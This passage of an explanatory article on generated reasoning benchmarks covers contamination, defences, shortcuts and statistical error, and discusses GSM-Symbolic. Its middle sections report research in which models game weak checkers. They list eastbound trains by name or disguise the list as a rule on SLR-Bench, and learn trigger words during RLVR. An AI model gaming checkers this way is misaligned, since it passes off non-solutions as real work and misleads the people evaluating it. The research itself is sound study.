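With this training, the small model beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 45.0% on the frozen set, but the small model's scores on 13 other benchmarks changed by between −0.8 and +5.4 points. Someone who saw only the two models' ArgGYM scores and didn't know about the training could easily conclude that the small model was better at reasoning in general.

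*BeyondBench* argues that learning a general method from similar problems is real learning, and that benchmarks should measure it. That is reasonable if the score is meant to show whether a model can solve these particular problems. Angulo and colleagues propose a better test, which is whether earlier exposure lets the model reach the score without using the ability claimed for it. A model trained on ArgGYM really can solve ArgGYM problems, but its score is poor evidence of a broader ability, and it's unfair to compare it with the score of a model that never had the practice.

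Large developers such as NVIDIA already train on collections of generated problems. The paper that calls Reasoning Core immune to contamination also releases 10 million examples from its generators for the first stage of training and another million for later stages. Reasoning Core can still be useful as a test, but readers can no longer assume that the models it scores are new to its tasks.

### Comparing the defences

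No single defence blocks all four routes:

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds drawn at test time | Repeated instances, if there are enough distinct problems | Practice on the same templates or generator |
| Deduplication by structure | Repeated numbers or templates | Overlap with training data that the evaluator can't search |
| Private templates | Training on those templates | Similar templates written by other people, and exposure during testing |
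| Held-out generators | Practice on those tasks | Practice on related tasks |
| Disclosure of training environments | Nothing directly | Incomplete or unknown records |

Deduplication gives each problem a fingerprint that ignores superficial differences, then removes any test problem whose fingerprint also occurs in the training data. The benchmark's author has to decide which differences to ignore. If the apple-box fingerprint includes k, m and b, about 101 of the 576 sets of numbers remain unseen after 1,000 random training draws, and the test can use those. If the fingerprint ignores the numbers too, all apple-box problems share one fingerprint, so deduplication removes them all from the test.

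Private templates block more of the routes by which test problems reach training data, but keeping them private is difficult. Srivastava and colleagues planned to release three sets of problems every quarter but never the code that generates them. They derive each seed from the name of the month and the text of the original question, both of which are public, so anyone who obtained the code could generate next month's test. Testing a model on its developer's servers also shows the developer the questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. The owner of the questions can run the model, or both sides can use a secure computing environment, though a commercial developer may refuse both.

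A held-out generator gives a stronger test, though training on related tasks still helps. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on some of Reasoning Gym's algebra tasks, its accuracy on a held-out algebra task rose by 11.7 points, to 16.7%. The benchmark's designer may count this gain as learning, but a comparison between two models is still uneven if one has had more training on related tasks.

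Disclosure is useful even though it doesn't prevent contamination. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score. It records which groups of problems the score covers, how much computation and how many attempts the model got, what the evaluator did about contamination, and whether the problems were regenerated. Evaluators can answer "unknown". Two outside coders checked 41 model reports and evaluation papers for the study, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination in its scheme. The coders often disagreed about when an item applied, so the paper's detailed percentages are rough.

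### Using frozen and fresh sets together

A frozen test set lets laboratories test models on exactly the same problems and repeat each other's results. People can also examine its problems one by one. But the longer the set is online, the more likely it is that a model has trained on it. A freshly generated set is much harder to memorise, but it may contain faults that nobody has seen, and two such sets can differ in difficulty by chance.

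The following procedure uses both, along with a set from private templates:

1. Count the distinct problems at each setting, ignoring names and labels, and use the overlap formula with a generous estimate of T. If a developer might train on a million problems, a setting needs about 100 million for an overlap below 1%. Enlarge or drop the settings that fall short.
2. Divide the templates by hash. Let the public generator produce only those on the training side, and keep the code for the rest private. If there are too few templates to divide, keep some whole task families private.
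3. Publish a frozen set with its seeds, answer keys and software versions. Use it for development and for comparison with older results.
4. Fix the models, prompts, settings and checker before drawing a fresh set. Then choose a seed at random from a large range and give every model the same problems. If outsiders might suspect the evaluator of trying several seeds and keeping the most convenient one, let them supply part of the seed.
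5. Draw another set from the private templates, matched to the fresh set in measured difficulty. Include a reference model with known training data that has practised on neither.
6. Keep the generator, seeds and answers out of reach during the test. Angulo and colleagues treat answers that a model finds while it is being tested as a separate kind of contamination, which no choice of training data can prevent.
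7. Compare the three scores:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen score well above fresh score | The model has memorised frozen problems | Whether the fresh problems are faulty or harder |
| Frozen and fresh scores equal, private score much lower | The model has practised on the public templates or generator | Whether the reference model shows the same drop |
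| All three scores equal | No sign of either | Whether the model has trained on similar private problems |

8. After the test, publish the fresh set's seed and the replies so that others can reproduce the result. The set is then frozen, and the next evaluation needs a new one. Keep the private templates private, and replace any that the evaluator had to send to an outside server.
9. Report the scores separately, with the seed ranges, the public generators each model is known to have trained on, and "unknown" where the developer hasn't said.

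## Correct answers that do not show the intended skill

A model can score well on problems it has never seen without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Such a *shortcut* can arise when a simple feature of the generated problems predicts the answer, or when the checker tests less than the task requires.

A generator can easily create a shortcut, as happens if the apple-box template is changed to ask the yes-or-no question "Are more than 50 apples left?" The answer is yes for 284 of the 576 numerical variants, so a program that always answers "no" gets 51% right. But a program that uses only the number of apples per box, and answers "yes" when it is 6 or more, gets 74% right without any subtraction or multiplication. A cap on frequent answers, like the one in Reasoning Core, wouldn't prevent this, because the answers are already almost evenly split.

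### Puzzles whose size predicts the answer

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied such regularities in SimpleLogic, a class of generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice, such as "Alice is happy", and rules, such as "if happy and cautious, then kind". The task is to decide whether another statement about her follows. The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to answer true or false. They also worked out by hand a set of weights with which BERT solves every SimpleLogic puzzle, which shows that the network was large enough for the task.

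They generated the puzzles in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and then works out what follows from them. The answer-first method decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any puzzle in the space, yet a model trained on one did much worse on the other. These are the results for puzzles that need six steps of reasoning:

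| Training puzzles | Accuracy on rule-first puzzles | Accuracy on answer-first puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | 69.2% | 99.0% |
| Rule-first, balanced by number of rules | 97.0% | 68.1% |

A model that had learned the logic would do equally well in both columns. Training on a mixture of the two methods didn't solve the problem. The model got 95.6% of new six-step puzzles from the mixture right, but only 55.2% of those generated after a small change to the answer-first method.

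One cause was the number of rules. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so statements are more often true in puzzles with many rules. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of rule-first puzzles with 80 rules. For the last row of the table, the researchers discarded puzzles until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for puzzles with up to 80 rules. Accuracy on answer-first puzzles rose by 11 points, so the model had been relying on the number of rules. The two columns still differed by 29 points, which must be due to other features or errors in reasoning.

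Balancing the answers by discarding puzzles can require generating many times more puzzles than are kept. If a share p of the puzzles in a group is true, and p is above one half, discarding true puzzles until the two answers are equally common leaves a share 2(1 − p) of the group. The generator therefore has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles as it keeps. Among puzzles with 15 facts, p is 90.8% and the factor is about 5. Fixing the average rule length as well can raise p to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules too raises p to 99.1% and the factor to about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features is infeasible.

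The experiment is outdated as a test of models, because BERT is tiny by current standards and learned the task only from these puzzles. But the link between rules and answers is a property of the puzzles, so a new benchmark that draws its rules at random will have it too. The conclusion about how hard it is to balance features applies only to generators that draw puzzles freely and discard the surplus, because a generator that builds puzzles in pairs can balance many features at once.

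### Pairs with opposite answers

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, built such pairs for the satisfiability problems described earlier, where the task is to decide whether a formula has a solution. They began with ordinary random formulas of 75 variables. At 3.5 clauses per variable, where almost every formula has a solution, most models were right nearly every time. At 5 or more, where almost none has one, most models' accuracy fell towards zero. These models called nearly every formula satisfiable, whatever it contained. GPT-5 and o1 were the main exceptions.

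For the paired test, the researchers took 70 unsatisfiable formulas of each size. A program made one small edit to each formula by adding or removing a "not", swapping one variable for another, or deleting a clause, and a solver confirmed that the edited formula had a solution. The two formulas in a pair have the same variables and almost the same clauses, but opposite answers. A model earns a point only if it classifies both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is 50% accurate but has a pair score of 0%, and one that guesses at random averages a pair score of 25%.

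With 25 variables, GPT-5 had a pair score of 79%. The other models were around 50% accurate, and those without extended reasoning typically had pair scores below 20%. Those pair scores are lower than random guessing would give because the models favoured one answer. With 50 variables, GPT-5's pair score was 35%, but that figure is rough because only about a fifth of its runs finished.

A pair score is lower than accuracy even for a model that uses no shortcut. If a model is right on a share r<sub>S</sub> of satisfiable formulas and r<sub>U</sub> of unsatisfiable ones, and its errors are independent, its pair score is about r<sub>S</sub> × r<sub>U</sub>. In a further test on graph colouring, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and a pair score of 60%. Independent errors account for all of this difference, since 0.77 × 0.77 is about 59%, but Zhang, Chen and Chen take it as a sign that accuracy overstates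 reasoning.

The two shares and the pair score together are more informative. If r<sub>S</sub> is far above r<sub>U</sub>, the model favours one answer. If the pair score is far below r<sub>S</sub> × r<sub>U</sub>, the model tends to give both formulas in a pair the same answer, as it would if it relied on features they have in common.

### A checker that accepts a list instead of a rule

SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*, requires a rule rather than a yes-or-no answer. Each task describes several trains, including details such as the colour and length of their cars, and states which travel east and which west. The model has to write the shortest rule, in the programming language Prolog, that separates the two groups. A typical rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

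The generator guards against surface cues. It draws the rule first, uses it to label random trains, and fills a fixed quota for each direction. It can also make a westbound copy of an eastbound train by changing only the details used in the rule. But the original checker only ran the submitted rule on the trains in the task and accepted it if every label was correct. An answer that just lists the labels ("train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound", and so on) passes this test, although it contains no rule.

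Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models list the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a general rule. Others disguise the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it contains car0_1 or car1_1 or …", naming one car from each eastbound train. To detect both forms, the researchers rerun the model's answer on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name but colours and lengths stay the same. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but both kinds of list fail because the names in them no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed copy.

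They tested models on 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty tiers. The middle columns count shortcuts, and the last column gives the share of hard tasks for which the model found a real rule:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Real rules on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
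| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

More than 90% of these shortcuts occurred in the two harder tiers. GPT-5 mini also used them more often at higher reasoning effort. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models used none.

The effect on scores is large. On the hard tasks, the original checker would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77% and GPT-5 at about 50%. Over all 1,000 tasks, it would have put GPT-5 nano slightly ahead of GPT-5, 84% to 82%, even though GPT-5 nano found real rules for only 47% of the tasks and GPT-5 found them for 82%.

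Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates wouldn't fix this, because on hard tasks the original checker accepts about 76% of nano's wrong answers but less than 1% of GPT-5's.

#### Whether training causes it

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because only RLVR-trained models in their sample produced them, though they had to presume the training method for the closed models. But in the same team's later results, on AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, more than half of the 56 entries have no shortcuts, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini. All the entries with more than 13 shortcuts are OpenAI models, including o3-mini with 140. Shortcuts don't always increase with reasoning effort. GPT-5 nano had 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. RLVR alone therefore doesn't explain which models take the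 shortcut, and details of each developer's training probably matter.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, using the original checker for the reward in one run and the renaming checker in the other. In the first run, the two checkers' rewards began to diverge around step 250. By the end, the original checker's reward was about 3.5 points higher on a scale of 10, and the reward for real rules had stopped rising. In the second run, the two rewards did not diverge. So training against a weak checker can produce this behaviour, and a better checker can prevent it, at least for a small model in a single pair of runs.

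All this evidence comes from one kind of task, and Helff and colleagues leave open how far it extends to mathematics or other reasoning. They also suggest that the disguised lists may reflect pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the instructions call for a rule, and a disguised list has the form of one.

SLR-Bench now includes both checkers, according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the page for the renaming tool. However, renaming would not catch a rule that just lists each eastbound train's particular combination of colours and lengths. Testing the rule on new trains would catch it, but could also reject a legitimate rule that fits all the trains shown and differs from the hidden one. Limiting the rule's length is fairer, since the task asks for a short rule.

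### Why an error that a model can trigger is worse than a random one

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared different checker errors by building them into a checker that was otherwise exact. The task, from Reasoning Gym, was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models with RLVR for 500 steps under each kind of error, then tested them on 500 new problems with the exact checker:

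| Error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the key | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved about 21% and 16% of the problems at the same sampling setting. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers therefore did little harm, while accepting every reply that contained a certain word did a lot of harm.

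The training algorithm compares four replies to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the checker accepts wrong answers at random half the time, a wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.5 and a correct one receives 1. The model can't make these errors more frequent, so getting the sum right remains the best way to increase its reward.

A reply containing "Certainly" always receives a reward of 1, whether or not its answer is correct. The model soon learns to include the word, and the checker's false-positive rate rises. Once all four replies contain it, they receive the same reward, which leaves the algorithm with no learning signal. Accuracy stops improving but doesn't collapse, because the model still does the arithmetic after saying "Certainly". When the rewarded word is "python", the model learns to write a program and then make up its output. The reward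 reinforces this habit even though it produces wrong answers, and the model loses its original ability.

To predict which triggers do this kind of damage, Egashira and colleagues calculate the *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse than average replies containing a trigger score on the exact checker. They then trained Olmo with various three-word triggers. "Reason step by" occurred in 13% of the untrained model's replies, and those replies were worse than average. Rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%, because the model ended up repeating the instructions. Replies containing "Let me verify" were also worse than average, but only 6% of replies contained it. The model stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

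The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer let through fewer wrong answers at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse training. How consistently the checker rewarded a wrong answer also mattered. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and training was nearly normal.

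False negatives did less harm than false positives because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though more slowly.

The researchers planted these errors themselves, in one arithmetic task. Gupta and Joshi's survey reaches a similar conclusion but notes exceptions. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for a random 30% of questions were reversed. A checker with a low error rate on ordinary replies may therefore still be unsafe for training, so its author also has to look for wrong answers that it accepts every time.

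### Tests for shortcuts

The first programs to run are one that guesses at random and one that always gives the most common answer, since their scores require no skill. Both should run separately at each difficulty level, because the mix of answers can change with difficulty, as it does in random satisfiability problems. A few programs that each use one simple feature, such as the length of the problem or the number of apples per box, are also useful. A model's score is no evidence of the intended skill unless it is higher than the scores of all these programs, and even then the model may be using a shortcut that none of them tried.

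The next test hides part of the problem needed to solve it, such as the number of damaged boxes, and trains a model to predict the answer from the rest. Training matters because an untrained model may not find the patterns that predict the answer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trains a model on some of a benchmark's questions, without the images, and has it predict the answers to the others. On VSI-Bench, which asks about filmed scenes, a simple classifier scored 43.0 when the questions were split at random and 38.8 when all questions about a scene were kept on the same side of the split. The designer of a generated benchmark can likewise report one score from a random split and another from a split that keeps all instances of a template together.

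A high score on incomplete problems proves that a shortcut exists, but not that other models use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given the full problem, these models correctly answered most of the cases that the partial-input models had failed. A low score doesn't prove that the benchmark is free of shortcuts either, because a pattern may depend on the hidden part. When *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) restored a single word of the missing sentence, its model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to contain no shortcut.

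Paired problems can remove many cues at once, but the pairing may introduce new ones. In Ruth's problem 54 apples are left, so "Are more than 53 apples left?" and "Are more than 54 apples left?" have opposite answers. If the generator makes such a pair for every variant, the number of apples per box no longer predicts the answer. But the number in the question is a multiple of the apples per box exactly when the answer is "no". A program that checks only this answers every question correctly without subtracting the damaged boxes.

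Asking about 48 and 60 apples, one box below and one box above the answer, removes that cue. A program that ignores the damaged boxes can still get 75% right, so the earlier tests must be rerun on the pairs. A high pair score shows only that the model noticed the difference that matters, not how it did so. When a problem has a solution the model can write out, such as variable settings that satisfy a formula, asking for that solution gives stronger evidence.

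Renaming tests whether an answer depends on labels that should be irrelevant. SLR-Bench runs the same answer on a renamed task, so the model replies only once and chance differences between replies can't affect the result. This works only if the answer refers to objects in the problem. For the apple boxes, the answer is just a number, so the tester has to rename things before the model replies and then compare scores over many problems. GSM-NoOp adds irrelevant clauses to word problems, which also shouldn't change the answer. A stable score after renaming rules out dependence on those names but not on other features.

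Results from larger rewrites are harder to interpret. When Zhang, Chen and Chen turned their 25-variable formulas into equivalent problems about graphs, GPT-5's pair score fell from 79% to about 27%. The model may have relied on the familiar form, or the graph problems may have been harder to work through.

The last test is to read answers that the checker accepted, which can reveal shortcuts nobody thought to test for. How many to read depends on how common the shortcut is. On SLR-Bench, 44% of the answers that the original checker would accept from GPT-5 nano are shortcuts, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly include one. For GPT-5 the share is 0.5%, and a random sample of 100 would contain none about 60% of the time. Reading more answers from the hardest tasks improves the odds of finding one.

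A stricter checker can select which answers to read, but its rejections need checking too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on programming tasks with about three tests each. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed a much larger set of tests confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The weak tests had raised the training reward by about 8 points, yet a model trained with the larger set did only 0.2 points better on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs also didn't grow during the 400 training steps. So a weak checker can inflate scores without teaching a model to exploit it, although a larger model or longer training might give a different result.

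## Sampling instances and testing whether a difference is real

A generator can easily produce thousands of instances, which can make a score look far more precise than it is. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 instances, but they come from only 100 templates. A model that solves one apple-box problem will probably solve most of the others, and one that misreads the sentence about throwing apples away will probably fail most of them. Each additional instance from a template therefore adds less information, and the fiftieth adds very little.

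Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 models on GSM-Symbolic and the 100 original questions, which gave them 51 versions of every problem. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, got either all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong on 56% of the templates. An older 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 10%.

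### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has T templates with m instances each, or n = Tm instances. Each result is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the model's overall accuracy. A single result has variance p(1 − p). If all n results were independent, their average would have variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on unlimited problems. At 80% accuracy on 5,000 independent questions, it is about 0.6 percentage points.

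Now let ρ be the correlation between two results from the same template, and assume that results from different templates are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each of the n results shares its template with m − 1 others, so n(m − 1) ordered pairs have covariance ρp(1 − p), and the rest have none. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives

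variance of the average = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second bracket is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the equivalent number of independent questions. With 50 instances per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so 5,000 questions are as informative as about 196 independent ones. The standard error at 80% accuracy is then √(0.8 × 0.2/196), or 2.9 points. The 95% margin of error is about ±5.6 points, five times the ±1.1 from the simple formula.

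The correlation is 0 if the model is equally accurate on every template, and 1 if it always solves some templates and always fails the others. GSM-Symbolic's published results allow a rough estimate. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the 5,000 instances into 50 sets of 100, each with one instance from every template. Since all the sets use the same templates, their scores differ only because of variation within templates, and the variance of a set's score is p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/100. If s is the standard deviation of the 50 scores, then

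ρ = 1 − 100s²/[p(1 − p)].

Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 2.99 points, so its correlation is about 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.54 for Llama 3 8B and 0.28 for GPT-4o. So 0.5 is a realistic value for small models on this benchmark.

Many published results ignore clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reports that the correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

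### More templates or more instances

If the number of templates stays fixed, adding instances soon stops helping, because the number of effective questions can never exceed T/ρ. With 100 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 200. These are the standard errors for a model with 80% accuracy:

| Templates | Instances per template | Total instances | Effective questions | Standard error |
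|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 909 | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 points |

Going from 10 to 50 instances per template takes five times as much computation and lowers the standard error by about 0.1 points. Spreading the same 5,000 instances over 500 templates cuts it by more than half.

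Templates take work to write, however. If a new template costs c times as much as running one more instance, the most precise result for a given budget comes from using

m = √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ]

instances per template. When c is 100 and ρ is 0.5, this is 10 instances. When ρ is only 0.1, it is 30.

More instances do help for learning about particular templates, such as whether a model fails apple-box problems with more than 15 boxes. They also help for claims about only the benchmark's 100 templates. The choice of templates then adds no error, and the standard error in the main example falls to √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5/5,000), or 0.4 points. But for a claim about grade-school word problems in general, the templates count as a sample of such problems, so the standard error is still 2.9 points.

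### Comparing models on the same problems

Suppose models A and B score 80% and 76%, each with a standard error of 2.9 points. If they answered problems from different templates, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.9² + 2.9²), or 4.1 points, so a 4-point lead could easily be chance. If they answered the same problems, much of the error cancels out, because a hard set of templates lowers both scores. The formula becomes

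SE<sub>difference</sub>² = SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2r × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>,

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the individual templates. If r is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points. The 95% interval for A's lead then runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points, so A is probably better, although the size of its lead remains uncertain.

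The evaluator doesn't need to estimate r separately. Subtracting B's accuracy from A's on each template gives T differences, and dividing their standard deviation by √T gives a standard error that accounts for both pairing and clustering, provided that every template has the same number of instances. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered comparisons and recommends publishing the differences, their standard errors and the correlation between models' scores.

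The same figures show how large a benchmark needs to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. A benchmark with a standard error of 1.8 points will usually detect a 5-point difference but often miss a 2-point one. Detecting a 2-point difference 80% of the time would take about 650 templates instead of 100.

Some of the noise comes from the random choice of words in each reply. Miller suggests averaging several replies to each question, but advises against changing the amount of randomness just to reduce the noise. The extra replies belong to the same template as the question they answer and don't count as new questions.

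### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step. Besides changing names and numbers, the researchers made versions with one clause removed and with one or two clauses added. In a question about the cost of a phone call, for example, the first added clause introduces a further price cut after 25 minutes, and the second a discount on large bills. A last version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are the average scores for five of the models:

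| Model | Original questions | One clause removed | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
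| o1-preview | 96.0% | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Scores stayed close to those on the original questions when only the names changed, but fell further and varied more when the numbers changed. Across the 50 sets with new names and numbers, Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15.

The irrelevant clauses had the largest effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most of the models shown did no better even when given eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, though a few weaker ones improved a great deal.

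Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is fragile and "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to logical reasoning. They base this on the variation in scores between sets, the lower scores with new numbers, the decline as clauses are added, and the GSM-NoOp results.

### Whether the variation is surprising

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) challenged most of this evidence in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They pointed out that a model with a 79% chance of solving each question will, by chance, score differently on different sets of 100. If the questions were independent, the standard deviation of its scores would be 4.1 points. Gemma 2 9B's was only 3.0, because every set used the same templates.

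The gaps between best and worst sets are also unremarkable. Among 50 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. For Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, that comes to 13 and 15 points, close to the gaps that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported. The gap tends to grow with the number of sets, so the standard deviation is the better figure to publish.

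Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that scores vary more when clauses are added, and suggested that pattern matching was becoming harder. Ivanova and colleagues reply that this variation is greatest when accuracy is near 50%, so it should increase as accuracy falls towards that level. This explains why the variation increases, but perhaps not by how much. With two clauses added, Gemma 2 9B's standard deviation was 6.0 points, while 100 independent questions at 41.8% accuracy give at most 4.9. Several other models show a similar excess. Sets of fewer than 100 questions would produce this excess, but the paper describes sets of 100.

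In an appendix to a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that Ivanova and colleagues start from the wrong idea of reasoning. They say that someone who truly understands a question should always solve it, whatever names it contains, and someone who doesn't should always fail, so a student who can do all the grade-school questions on a test and none of the high-school ones will get the same score every time. By this standard, changing the names should not change the results, yet Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had solved.

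This definition is coherent, and the models don't meet it, but it is very demanding because a single copying mistake would count against a model. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people also make occasional mistakes, but expect very few on such simple questions. The variation therefore shows that these models were unreliable, but it can't show whether the cause was poor reasoning or errors in execution.

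### Whether the drop is real

The two sides also disagree about how to test the drop from the original questions to the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the 50 set scores with the score on the originals, treated as a fixed number. For Gemma 2 9B, the average of the 50 sets has a standard error of 2.99/√50, or 0.42 points, so the model's 7.9-point drop is about 19 standard errors. The drop was significant for every model they tested this way except GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

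The score on the originals is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 questions. If the originals were ordinary instances of their templates, their score would vary by about 3 points, as much as the score on any other set. Measured against that variation, Gemma 2 9B's drop is only about 2.6 standard errors. The drop could still be real, but the evidence is far weaker than the t-test suggests.

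Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both scores, and found that 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. But this test ignores the pairing between the original questions and their variants, so it can miss real differences. Ivanova and colleagues couldn't use a paired test because Mirzadeh and colleagues had published averages rather than results for each question. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument. However one defines reasoning, though, a claim that scores dropped needs such a test.

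Two of the four significant results are doubtful for another reason. In GSM-Symbolic's table, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version have different scores on the original questions but identical scores on the new ones, and so do the two versions of Llama 3 8B. This looks like a copying error. When Długosz and colleagues reran the basic version of Gemma 7B, its drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. In their rerun of Llama 3 8B, a gain of 13.6 points became a drop of 7.6.

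Ivanova and colleagues also tested for a general trend, first in a group of seven models chosen to be as unrelated as possible and then in a second, overlapping group. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 and 0.078. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, so this is weak evidence of a general drop. The evidence is even weaker because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easier than typical instances of their templates, every model's performance would appear to drop.

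### Larger numbers in the new questions

The originals were probably easier. Ivanova and colleagues examined the template that GSM-Symbolic uses as its example, a question about a child's toys. The original question has 62 toys and the answer 14, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original. Using a model of addition errors fitted to Phi-3.5-mini's results, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with these ranges and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to Phi-3.5-mini's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

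In their revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the range of numbers doesn't increase significantly and that the models handle such numbers well. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But if a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for 2.3 points of the 7.9-point drop.

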